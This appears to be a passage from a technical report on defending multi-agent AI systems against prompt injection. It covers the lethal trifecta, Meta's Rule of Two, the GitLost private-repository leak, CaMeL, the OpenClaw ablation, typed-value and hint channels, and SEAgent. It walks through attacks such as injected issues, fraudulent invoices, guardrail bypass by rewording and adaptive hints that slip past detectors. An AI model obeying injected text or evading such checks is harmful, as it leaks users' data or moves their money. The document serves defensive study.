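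Newer models resist more attacks unaided. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, found that 97.2% of 22,899 recorded attacks failed against a single agent running gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with no added defences. But contestants had written those attacks against older models, so an attacker who studied the newer one would probably do better. Even at the measured rate, about 28 of every thousand such emails would succeed, and a mailbox that anyone can write to will receive many attempts. The argument for separation holds as long as an attacker can take control of the agent at all.

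An agent that lacks a tool can sometimes still produce the tool's effect if it has a shell. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes this problem in GitHub Actions, the company's service for running automatic jobs on a code repository. By default, everything in a job shares one trust domain, so an agent with a shell can search configuration files and logs for credentials that belong to other components.

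GitHub closed these routes for its own agents by running each one in an isolated container behind a firewall. A separate proxy holds the key to the language model, and a separate gateway holds the keys to the MCP servers. Coding work needs compilers and scripts, so the agent can see most of the host machine's files, but GitHub mounts them read-only and covers selected folders with empty ones.

It is particularly hard to keep an agent from sending data out. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a tool can leak stolen data if it can request a web page, load an image or show the user a link to click, because the web address can contain the data. A developer who has removed the obvious sending tools still has to check the others for these abilities.

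### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The claim that serious harm requires several powers together comes largely from Willison. His "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the private data and send it out. In 2025, GitHub's MCP server had all three. It could read private repositories and public issues, which are bug-tracker entries that strangers can write, and it could publish what it found in a proposed code change.

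By then Willison had collected dozens of such cases, in products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data left by. The models were presumably still as easy to mislead, so these fixes are decent evidence that removing one of the three powers can stop a theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

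- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and can't continue in a new session with a fresh context, the agent should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without real data. To restrict C, the developer can limit new messages to trusted recipients or have the user check each draft. Meta's other examples follow the same pattern:

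| Agent | Properties it keeps | What the developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent opens only web addresses that trusted sources returned |
| Web researcher | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox without saved logins, and the agent gets little private information |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | A filter removes data according to who wrote it |

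The travel assistant still makes bookings, so its compliance with the rule depends on how carefully someone reads the confirmation. Meta concedes that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. The coding agent depends on its filter to identify each author correctly.

Willison initially welcomed Meta's rule as an improvement on his own trifecta, because the trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's C also covers an agent that deletes or alters something. But he soon objected, in a comment preserved in *New prompt injection papers*, that Meta treats the combination of A and C as safe, although untrusted input and the ability to change state can do harm without any private data. GitHub's designers considered such a case, in which a manipulated agent without any secrets floods a project with pointless issues or adds objectionable links. Making an exception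 for this pair would fix the rule but, as Willison says, make it less simple.

Mistakes and overreach don't fit the argument well either, because neither requires untrusted content. Even if Meta's internal coding agent read only trusted material, it could still delete the wrong branch. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges and calls it a supplement to least privilege. Withholding a tool also prevents its accidental misuse, but a developer who divides tools only to keep A, B and C apart may leave a trusted agent with far more power than it needs.

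Meta also describes how one agent can change configuration during a session. The agent researches on the web with A and C, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Any injected text stays in its context, but the agent cannot send internal data out. The developer should also block edits to the internal systems, since C includes state changes and an attacker may want to corrupt records rather than read them.

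Orchestrated systems raise a harder question because every specialist has its own session. The table applies the three properties to the supplier example:

| Agent | A: untrusted content | B: sensitive access | C: change or outward action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Emails | The invoices mailbox | None beyond submitting fields |
| Matcher | Fields from the emails | Purchase orders and vendor records | None |
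| Orchestrator | The other agents' results | Invoice status | Only by assigning work |
| Payer | Whatever the orchestrator passes on | The bank account | Payments |

Every agent satisfies the rule if only the original emails count as untrusted. But if anything derived from an email also counts, the payer has all three properties as soon as it receives an invoice's bank details. Meta requires a new session to have a fresh context, which suggests the stricter reading, because a context that begins with another agent's notes on an email isn't really fresh.

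### A separated agent that still leaked

*GitInject* (2026), a study of agents that work in software build pipelines, shows how easily one agent can have all three powers. The agents it describes read proposed code changes, issues and comments from outsiders. They also inherit a token with access to the repository, can run shell commands and can post comments that every contributor sees.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a 2026 product, is meant to make this kind of work safe through separation. A team writes plain-text instructions, for example to sort new issues, and an agent carries them out as an automatic job. In its threat model, GitHub assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse its legitimate channels.

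The agent therefore has read-only access. To post a comment or propose a change, it places a request in a buffer. After the agent finishes, ordinary software checks whether the team allowed that type of operation and whether the agent stayed within a limit, such as three proposed changes per run. The software also removes unwanted content, such as web addresses, and looks for passwords and keys. A separate job with write permission then carries out the requests that pass. GitHub claims that "even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify repository state."

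On 7 July, the security company Noma Labs published an attack called GitLost that extracted private data from such a workflow. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, the workflow ran when someone assigned an issue. It read the issue and posted a comment in reply, and it could read both public and private repositories in the same organisation. Noma's researchers wrote an issue in a public repository, and the agent copied the contents of a file from a private one into a public comment.

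This was not GitHub's default configuration, because a workflow can read other repositories only if the developer supplies an access token. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to excessive permissions combined with a guardrail that the researchers could bypass through wording. The model refused one version of the injected instruction but obeyed another. Noma used its own repositories, so the test shows that the leak is possible but not how many organisations have a similar workflow.

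Under Meta's rule, the agent had A because strangers can write issues, B because its token opened private repositories, and C because it could trigger a public comment. GitHub had separated the authority to write from the agent that read, but this harm required only one comment, which was the workflow's normal output. The comment would probably also have passed a check for passwords and web addresses, since a project's description file usually looks like ordinary prose.

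Separating agents protects private data only if the agent that reads public issues can't access that data. A team could have one agent that answers public issues without access to private repositories, and another that works on private code and never reads what strangers write. AWS's *Design principles* for agent security similarly recommend dividing memory, tools and channels along trust boundaries, and add that the agent itself is not a trust boundary.

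GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes two GitHub settings for doing this. One limits an agent to named repositories, which can remove B. The other hides content below a chosen level of trust, which can remove or reduce A. Neither can give the agent more access than the workflow's token allows.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the flaw has no fix in code, and that GitHub had not added a warning Noma proposed about sharing keys between repositories. The model's tendency to follow injected text does have no fix in code, but a narrower token would have prevented the leak. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October, still describes the gateway as maintaining "strict privilege separation". That description is fair for write permissions, but a developer could mistake it for a promise of confidentiality.

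### An orchestrator that only routes

Developers who separate the roles have two main layouts, which differ in whether the orchestrator or the specialists have most of the tools. In the routing layout, the specialists have the tools and the orchestrator has few of its own, as in the supplier example.

This layout suits work whose next steps depend on what the agents find. For example, if an invoice refers to an earlier message, the orchestrator can ask the reader agent to find it. Each specialist needs only a short policy. FINOS requires the runtime to check permissions at every call and never expand them during a session without new authorisation. If an attacker takes over the matcher, the damage should be limited to what the matcher's few tools can do.

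The weakness is the orchestrator. It reads results that come from untrusted content and then decides what every specialist does next. Its own list of tools may be empty, but if the specialists carry out any request it makes, its effective reach is everything they can do:

orchestrator's reach = reader's tools ∪ matcher's tools ∪ payer's tools

Even without tools of its own, an orchestrator can still combine the specialists' powers, though less visibly, if they carry out whatever it asks. The specialists therefore need conditions for acting that the orchestrator can't satisfy by itself. For example, the payer can't pay without the sealed payment grant from the approval service, however the orchestrator words the request.

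*Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes how ConductorOne, which sells software for managing employees' access, designed agents that approve or deny access requests. The company found two levels of trust insufficient, so it built several agents with different clearance levels. An employee who asks for access has an obvious motive to mislead the agent reading the request, so even a message from inside the company is untrusted here.

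### A planner that never reads the content

The opposite layout gives the tools to a planner and keeps untrusted content away from it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model that can use tools and a quarantined model that can't. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs both models and carries data between them. If a clerk asks for a summary of the latest supplier email, the work proceeds as follows:

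1. The privileged model receives the clerk's request and asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it under the name V1 and tells the privileged model only that V1 exists.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of V1.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as V2.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display V2, and the clerk reads the summary.

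The privileged model never receives the text of the email or the summary, so an injected instruction can corrupt the summary but can't reach the model that can call tools. Willison allows one exception, for output that software can verify, such as one category from a fixed list. He also describes a related pattern in which a separate sub-agent reads each file and returns only whether it is relevant.

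This layout is secure only if the clerk's request and the controller's code can be trusted. Willison warned that someone might trick the clerk into pasting hostile text into the request, and that one programming error leaking an email to the privileged model would defeat the protection. He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and unpleasant to use.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a more basic flaw. A safe plan can still use data that an attacker has changed. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes their example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a correct plan, but the quarantined model follows an instruction injected into the notes and returns the attacker's address, so the assistant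 sends the document there. In the supplier example, the same flaw would let a fraudulent invoice change the account number without changing the plan.

CaMeL, DeepMind's system, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks which values derive from which others and checks a policy before each tool call. A plan for an invoice might look like this:

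```
message = read_message(314)
fields  = quarantined_read(message, [supplier, amount, account])
record  = vendor_record(fields.supplier)
pay(to = record.account, amount = fields.amount)
```

Everything in `fields` comes from an email, so a policy could forbid paying `fields.account` and accept an account from the firm's vendor records instead. But the supplier name used to find the vendor record also comes from the email. A strict policy would therefore treat `record.account` as untrusted too and ask a person. A looser policy would accept it because strangers can't edit the vendor records. Under the looser policy, a fraudster could cause a payment to the wrong supplier, but not to an account outside those records. The amount also comes from the email, so it needs its own check against the purchase order.

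The DeepMind researchers claim strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft, but they don't regard prompt injection as solved. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and if a policy often asks users for permission, they will again tend to approve requests out of habit. Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't rely on more AI to detect attacks. Because the planner never sees the tools' results, a firm could also protect privacy by renting a powerful model for planning and running a small one on its own machines to read the private data.

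Plan-then-execute is a simpler design in this family. A planner writes the full list of steps before any tool returns data, and an executor carries them out. Text in a tool's result can't add a step or change the order, a property that Del Rosario and colleagues call control-flow integrity. They also recommend giving the executor only the tools for its current step. The planner may need no tools at all.

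Data passed between steps is still exposed here too. If the plan is to find a company report on the web and email a summary to the chief executive, an attacker who controls the website can put malicious content in the email without changing the plan. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore add checks on inputs and outputs, and human approval for critical actions. They also describe executors that are full agents with their own loops, which could misuse any tool they have for the current step, so larger steps weaken the protection.

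A fixed plan is also useless if it is wrong. Many systems let the planner revise it, but if the planner first reads the failed step's output, that untrusted content can influence the new plan. One remedy is to check every plan, including revised ones, against fixed rules before it runs. ACE, a research system that Del Rosario and colleagues describe, checks its plans against rules about where information may flow and then runs them in an isolated environment.

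The layouts differ in what a developer has to trust:

| | Routing orchestrator | Planner with a quarantined reader |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads untrusted content | Specialists, and the orchestrator through their results | Only the quarantined model |
| Who can call powerful tools | Specialists | The planner, through the controller |
| Can the content change the plan? | Yes | No, unless the planner sees it when revising |
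| What must be trustworthy | The specialists' checks on each request | The user's request, the controller and the data policy |
| Likely failure | The orchestrator passes on a harmful request | A correct plan runs with false data |

The planner layout is safer for tasks whose steps someone can list in advance, such as paying invoices. It can't handle a request to do whatever Alice asks in an email, because the steps are in the email. A routing orchestrator can handle that request, but only by letting the email influence what happens next.

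Some descriptions make the difference less clear. Willison's privileged model never sees text that the quarantined model wrote. In the version that Del Rosario and colleagues describe, the quarantined model extracts information into a strict format and the planner reads the result, so a free-text field could carry an instruction to the planner. Cheng and Tsao's experiment on role separation uses a similar, looser design.

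### The OpenClaw ablation

Cheng and Tsao, of the security company Trend Micro's TrendAI Lab, tested role separation in OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. They ran an ablation, adding and removing parts of a defence to see how much each contributed.

The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which contestants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Of 461,640 submissions, 41,173 had succeeded in the challenge's first phase, and removing duplicates left 22,899. Cheng and Tsao ran these against a single gpt-5-mini agent that could read the emails and send messages. They used the 649 attacks that succeeded as the test set for the rest of their experiments.

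The full defence has two parts. Agent isolation divides the work between a reader agent, which sees the emails and can only store a summary, and an actor agent, which can send email but sees only the summary. Structured output makes the summary a record with fixed fields for the sender, subject, main content and action items. The researchers tested each part separately, then both together, on the same 649 attacks.

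| Scenario | Attacks | Structured output alone | Two agents alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise two emails | 149 | 6 (4.0%) | 1 (0.7%) | 0 |
| Summarise ten emails | 211 | 30 (14.2%) | 1 (0.5%) | 0 |
| Answer from retrieved emails | 116 | 7 (6.0%) | 0 | 0 |
| Protect budget figures in retrieved emails | 173 | 49 (28.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| All | 649 | 92 (14.18%) | 2 (0.31%) | 0 |

With structured output alone, the agent that read the hostile email still had the sending tool, and 92 attacks succeeded. Two succeeded when the tools were split between two agents, and none succeeded when the split was combined with structured output. A software check also searched the summaries for email addresses and other signs of an attack, but the researchers had set it only to record its findings, so it didn't block any attacks.

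Cheng and Tsao calculate that two agents alone were 323 times better than the baseline. That ratio overstates the improvement, because the baseline is 100% only because each of the 649 test attacks was selected for having beaten the single agent once. Language models vary from run to run, and an attack that works half the time would often fail on a second attempt against the same agent. Cheng and Tsao report no such second run, so part of the fall from 100% to 14.18% may have nothing to do with structured output. The comparison between 14.18% and 0.31% is safer, because both configurations faced the same selected attacks.

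The researchers also convert their results to success rates across all 22,899 attacks, which gives 0.009% for two agents alone. This assumes that the 22,250 attacks that failed against one agent would also have failed against two. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Zero successes in 649 attacks is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.46%, the rate at which all 649 would fail 5% of the time (1 − 0.05^(1/649)). This calculation treats the attacks as independent, but contestants probably submitted many variants of the same ideas, so the uncertainty is larger. The difference between two successes and none is weak evidence that structured output adds anything to isolation. If both designs had the same low success rate and two attacks succeeded in total, both would be against the two-agent design about a quarter of the time by chance.

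The contestants had no reason to write text that would survive a summary and then persuade another agent. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they ran no adaptive attacks against the two-agent design. This is the most serious gap in the experiment, because adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues beat defences that had reported attack success rates near zero.

The results also don't include task utility. The legitimate tasks were to summarise emails and answer questions about them, so a system that never sent anything would also have scored 0%. An in-house assistant also has to send the right messages, and the experiment doesn't show whether the actor could still do so from a summary.

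Cheng and Tsao describe isolation as a hard constraint that holds regardless of how the model behaves. This is true of the reader agent, which has no sending tool, but not of the whole system, because the actor agent has that tool and two attacks reached it through the reader's summary. Even with the full defence, injected content appeared in 63.7% of the reader's summaries, so the result of zero successful attacks depended partly on how the actor responded to what it read. The experiment is still encouraging because splitting the tools stopped nearly all of a large set of previously successful attacks without retraining the model.

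### The whole system still holds every power

The two residual attacks in OpenClaw illustrate the most serious objection to role separation. Each agent may lack some power, but to be useful the system as a whole must still be able to read a stranger's email, open private records and send money. An attacker doesn't need one agent with all three powers if the agents will pass an instruction along, so safety then depends on what they pass to one another.

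Willison made a similar point about chaining models in 2023. If a model reads hostile text, its output may contain the same attack in another form, and the next model is no better able to recognise it. Adding agents doesn't necessarily add protection. When four agents pass free text along a chain, an injected instruction might get lost at any of the three handovers, but the receiving agent may also treat it as a legitimate request from the previous agent.

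Separation is still useful despite this objection, because text has to pass between the agents' contexts, and ordinary software can inspect or restrict it there. A single agent reads hostile text in the same context that produces the payment request, so the developer has nowhere to intercept the text before then. Separation also means that a stolen credential gives access to fewer systems, and that an honest mistake by the reader agent can't move money by itself. But if the developer lets any text through, the boundary does little more than delay hostile text.

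Payments are an easier case than customer support, because an invoice number and a sealed grant can replace almost everything the orchestrator might otherwise tell the payer. In customer support, the specialist that issues refunds may need to know what the customer complained about, and that information comes from text the customer wrote.

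## What agents may pass to one another

Suppose a customer emails to say that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. A reader agent opens the email. A separate refund agent has a tool that returns money but doesn't see the email, so the reader has to send it a message about the complaint. Whatever the customer wrote can influence that message.

Messages between agents need their own limits, because controls on the refund tool don't cover them. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a system that enforces its policies where agents call tools, and acknowledges that this does not secure the messages between agents. A tool check can cap the refund, but it can't determine whether the refund agent is acting on a complaint or on an injected instruction.

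Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, attacked IsolateGPT, in which an orchestrator, called the hub, plans the work and isolated components, called spokes, each hold a tool. When the hub received hostile text from a document database, 43% to 55% of attacks succeeded, depending on the type of harm. When a spoke received it, 3% to 6% succeeded. Isolating the tools gave little protection once the text had reached the hub.

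### From full transcripts to opaque references

A developer can choose among several kinds of message. The table lists them from loosest to strictest.

| What the refund agent receives | Example | What the customer's text can do |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | The email and everything the reader wrote about it | Address the refund agent directly |
| Free-text summary | "The customer says the lamp in order 5512 arrived broken" | Reach the refund agent in the reader's words |
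| Fixed fields, some with free text | order: 5512, complaint: "lamp arrived broken" | Reach the refund agent through the complaint field |
| Typed values | order: 5512, reason: damaged, photo: yes | Change the values, but add no words |
| Opaque reference | V1, which stands for the complaint | Nothing, until a program or person opens V1 |

A full transcript preserves the most information, but it puts any hostile text back into the context of an agent that can call powerful tools. A summary removes some of that text but may keep the harmful part. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) warns that free conversation between agents can carry persuasion as well as facts, so agents may accept false context from a compromised peer.

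If messages have fixed fields, ordinary software can reject malformed ones. In *LLM-X* (2026), a system for negotiation between people's personal agents, each message has a defined type, such as an offer or an acceptance. Before delivering a message, a gateway checks it against a schema that lists the fields and what each may contain.

One agent can pass another an opaque reference, an idea from Willison's design with a privileged and a quarantined model. For example, if V1 stands for a customer's complaint, the refund agent can tell the harness to attach V1 to the refund record without reading the complaint. This is enough if the agent only has to move the complaint, but not if it has to decide whether the complaint justifies a refund.

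Language-theoretic security offers a general principle for choosing among these formats. As *CoordX Types* (2026) summarises it, this approach treats every input as a language. A program should recognise the whole input before processing any of it, and the language should be no more powerful than the task requires. If the refund agent only needs to know which of eight reasons applies, the format should allow only those eight reasons.

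A valid format doesn't give a message authority. *Bounded Agents* (2026) treats messages from sub-agents as data and accepts authorisation only from a signed record that the infrastructure holds. A field that reads "approved: yes" should therefore not release a refund by itself. A valid format also doesn't prove who sent the message. KQML and FIPA-ACL, two older languages for software agents, defined message structures, but according to *CoordX Types*, neither the KQML paper nor FIPA's specification of message structure explained how to authenticate a message. The harness should attach the sender's identity outside the text that the model writes.

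### How much a message can carry

The capacity of a message in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different messages the sender could choose:

```
yes or no                  log2(2)               =     1 bit
one of eight categories    log2(8)               =     3 bits
200 tokens of free text    200 × log2(100,000)   ≈ 3,300 bits
```

The last line assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its figure is an upper limit, because sensible text is much more predictable than a random series of tokens. Even so, 200 tokens give an attacker who controls the reader room to describe a new task, supply a bank account and explain why the matter is urgent, whereas 3 bits only let the attacker choose among eight messages that the developer wrote in advance.

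A message's capacity is a poor measure of the damage it can do, though. Suppose the payer agent in the supplier example releases €4,800 when the reader reports that a delivery note is attached. If a fraudulent email changes that answer from no to yes, one wrong bit releases the payment. Narrow messages stop an attacker from giving the payer new instructions, but not from passing it false information.

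A false fact has to be checked against evidence the attacker can't change. *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work together, includes a message format that partly does this. Software writes one line with the sender's position, load and current goal. A second line contains an observation from the available evidence, and the model adds one short sentence of its own. Guards reject unsupported coordinates, invented quantities and inconsistent claims about how much a warehouse can hold.

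Such guards work because the simulation has records of the true values. A shop can likewise use its records to confirm that order 5512 exists and what the customer paid, but not that the lamp was broken. It can ask for a photograph, send expensive claims to a person, or accept some fraud on cheap ones.

### Free text inside fixed fields

In the OpenClaw experiment, the reader could write any sentence in the content field of the record it passed on, so the record was less strict than it looked. This helps explain why Cheng and Tsao found injected content in 63.7% of the summaries (about 413 of 649).

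The figure comes from a software search for suspicious patterns. The search can miss a reworded instruction or flag a harmless address, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

A schema check wouldn't have stopped the injected content, because it can confirm that the content field contains text, and an injected instruction is text. The action-items field seems even riskier because it describes what somebody should do next, so an attacker's request fits there naturally.

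Cheng and Tsao argue that the record still helps because it separates an instruction from the persuasive text around it. This separation may explain why no attack succeeded against their full defence. They also concede that the defence would weaken if an attacker found an instruction that stayed intact in one of the record's fields and got the second agent to follow it.

Attackers can also hide instructions outside a message's main text. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* describes instructions placed in the metadata of an otherwise valid message, where a filter that scans only the main text misses them. File names and email subject lines therefore need the same checks as the body.

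For the email assistant, a developer could drop the action-items field and take the task from the user's request. The content field is harder to replace because the second agent may need the information in it. Researchers have tried replacing the text with typed values or making it very short.

### Replacing text with typed values

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026) let a quarantined agent send a privileged agent only four types of value: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers, and choices from a list the developer wrote. A message can combine several values and can also include opaque references, which the privileged agent can use but not read.

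The researchers limit the length of lists so that an attacker can't encode a sentence as a long series of permitted values. By the same reasoning, a developer should give every number a range, since a long enough number can also encode text. Messages sent to the quarantined agent are unrestricted, because it can't act on what it learns.

The paper tests the method with three agents. The first shops online, where a hostile reviewer tries to stop it from buying the right product. The quarantined agent reads each review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is. The privileged agent uses the median of each score and the number of reviews. One dishonest review among many can't move the median far, although a seller who writes most of the reviews could.

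The second agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined agent turns the other person's messages into a list of time slots from a fixed weekly timetable and stores the meeting description under an opaque reference. The attacker tries to get private details from the user's calendar.

The third agent fixes software bugs described in real reports from the SWE-bench benchmark. The quarantined agent reads the report, investigates a copy of the code and returns a bug category, the expected size of the repair and a list of suspicious places. It identifies each place by a file number and line numbers. The harness replaces the file number with the file's path, which is safe as long as outsiders can't name files in the repository.

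A planner that has not seen the report then writes three repair plans. A judge that has seen the report chooses one and returns only its number. An attacker who controls the judge can make it choose the worst plan but can't add a fourth. Finally, the privileged agent makes the repair on a clean copy of the code.

| Task and model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, typed values | Task utility, no defence | Task utility, typed values |
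|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling, GPT-4o | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug repair, GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the attacker's words never reach the privileged agent. The utility results are more informative. Meeting times can be chosen from a fixed list, so the scheduling agent lost no utility. But a bug report often explains how the program should behave, and a category and a line number leave that out. The defended agent repaired 42 fewer of the 180 bugs than the undefended one. Settling on the format for bug reports also took considerable testing, so a developer can't expect the first schema to work.

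The attack rates measure only whether the agent followed an injected instruction. Jacob and colleagues exclude false information from their threat model but acknowledge that a hostile report could still lead the quarantined agent to return misleading values. For the refund agent, "reason: damaged" may be validly formatted but false.

The scheduling agent may have another weakness that the tests would not have revealed. It writes the meeting description into the calendar without reading it, but the next time it arranges a meeting, it reads the calendar, which now contains an outsider's text. Each test arranged only one meeting, so none covered this case. The harness would also have to keep these descriptions opaque whenever the agent later reads the calendar.

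### Sending short hints

Typed values work poorly when the developer can't predict what the privileged agent will need to know. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) allows free text instead, but only a little at a time. Its Explore Agent reads untrusted content but can't take privileged actions, which are left to a Safe Agent that can't read the content.

The Explore Agent can also see everything the Safe Agent has done so far. At each step, it can send a hint containing the information the Safe Agent still needs for its next action. If the Safe Agent has already opened the right file, for example, the hint might only need to name the faulty function, which takes far fewer words than summarizing the whole bug report. Hints are limited to 100 characters in two of the benchmarks and 200 in AgentDojo.

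A separate model call also checks each hint for signs of injection and blocks suspicious ones. In the coding tests, the Safe Agent's instructions describe hints as untrusted background information.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Twin Agent | Task utility, no defence | Task utility, Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with injected reports, GPT-5.2 | 97.0% | 0% | 61.2% | 62.5% |
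| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% | 0.1% | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.7% | 3.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% |

DecodingTrust-Agent tests agents on customer-management and finance tasks. The researchers used 60 of them, so 3.3% is two successful attacks.

On bug repair, the hints avoided the large loss that typed values had caused, although the two studies used different sets of bugs. An agent that received no information from the report repaired no bugs. On AgentDojo's workplace-messaging tasks, utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, a drop that the benchmark's average does not show. CaMeL completed 30.9% of AgentDojo tasks in the same comparison, with fewer retries than its designers allow.

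The researchers then wrote attacks with knowledge of the defence. They prepared malicious hints for the Safe Agent and added an instruction to the bug report that made the Explore Agent copy them every time. In full runs, the hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of those, or 4.7% of all cases. When the researchers repeated the 11 runs five times each, none of the 55 attempts succeeded. The failures therefore seem to depend partly on chance, so an attacker who can file many bug reports could still succeed.

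Twin Agent relies on the assumption that a short text can't both take control of a strong model and avoid the detector. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of this. By the same calculation as before, 100 printable characters can carry up to about 660 bits, enough for many damaging shell commands. The limit also applies per step, and a long task has many steps. The researchers didn't test an attack developed over several turns because they considered it too expensive to run, so they don't know how well the defence would resist one.

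In tests of hint limits between 50 and 200 characters, longer hints improved utility but also made attacks more successful. The utility figures came from only 20 bugs. With limits of 50 or 100 characters, the system cost roughly twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

Typed values seem better for refunds, where a shop can list the questions in advance. Short hints suit work such as bug repair if someone reviews the result before it takes effect.

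### Labels that follow the data

SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, tracks where information has been and leaves the content of messages alone. As the agents work, it draws a graph of the users, agents, tools and document databases, with an arrow wherever information passes from one to another. Before each tool call, ordinary software searches the graph for a forbidden route.

The software recognises these routes by labels. Each tool has five, which cover what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is private and whether its output can be trusted. Ji and colleagues label a tool that reads Gmail messages as external and its output as "unfiltered", their term for content that nobody has verified. They label a bill-payment tool as one that executes an action of high sensitivity. With those labels, an invoice would take this route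 through the supplier example:

```
1  clerk → orchestrator       "pay the new invoices"
2  orchestrator → reader      "extract message 314"
3  reader → read_email        call
4  read_email → reader        result: EXTERNAL, UNFILTERED
5  reader → orchestrator      supplier, invoice number, amount
6  orchestrator → payer       "pay invoice 314"
7  payer → pay_bill           call: EXECUTE, HIGH

Route to check:
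read_email → reader → orchestrator → payer → pay_bill

Deny if    the first tool is EXTERNAL and UNFILTERED
and        the last tool can WRITE or EXECUTE
and        the last tool's sensitivity is MODERATE or HIGH
```

The route meets all three conditions, so SEAgent should block the payment, but it might not do so with the policy as published. That policy describes a route with three points (a tool, anything, then another tool), while the invoice's route has five. The published algorithm compares a policy only with routes of the same length, and SEAgent allows any call that matches no policy. A firm would have to write a policy for each route length or change the algorithm to search routes of any length.

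With that correction, the check would also block honest invoices, because they take the same route as fraudulent ones. The labels apply to tools, so the check can't distinguish an invoice number from a changed bank account. CaMeL can make that distinction because it tracks individual values. SEAgent can prompt a person for approval instead of refusing, and the person can allow the route permanently. For invoices, permanent approval would also open the route to the next fraudulent email.

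Dividing the work into two rounds would be safer, since SEAgent starts each round with a new graph. In the first round, the reader extracts the fields and the clerk approves the invoice. The approval service then starts a second round, in which the payer receives only the sealed grant for that payment. The second graph begins with the approval service, so the email isn't on the route. The clerk's approval has to justify starting a new graph, or the second round only hides where the information came from.

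SEAgent stopped every attack on two benchmarks, cutting the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero. The paper measures task utility on a different benchmark, API-Bank, so it doesn't report how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks could still be completed under the same policies. The table shows the share of correct tool calls on API-Bank.

| Tools needed for the task | No defence | SEAgent | Tasks wrongly blocked by SEAgent |
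|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 0% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 5.1% |

The low rate of false alarms may not carry over to office work. According to Ji and colleagues' labels, the policy would stop an agent from sending any email after it had read one. It would therefore block an assistant that answers mail on almost every request.

API-Bank produced only two false alarms. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. The researchers suggest a real deployment could label Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms but also let text that anyone can edit influence health records.

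The labels can be wrong. A language model proposed them and people corrected them. The two sets of labels mostly matched, but the model rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, while people rated it moderate. Under the policy above, that difference determines whether the software checks the tool.

The evidence is thin for systems with several agents. In the main case study, a search agent from an outside supplier persuaded a smart-lock agent to try to unlock a front door, but SEAgent blocked the attempt. The researchers also ran a larger test with teams of five and nine agents, but they switched the policies off because the simulated tools lacked the details needed for labels. That test therefore measured only the overhead and the effect of SEAgent's memory system.

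### Channels nobody planned

All these designs control the messages that the harness handles. Agents can also pass information through anything that one can write to and another can read. If the reader saves a note about a supplier's "new account" in a shared memory, the payer may find it a week later. An error log may contain text from a malformed invoice, which an agent investigating failed payments will read. The text arrives without a schema check or a length limit, and usually without a record of who wrote it.

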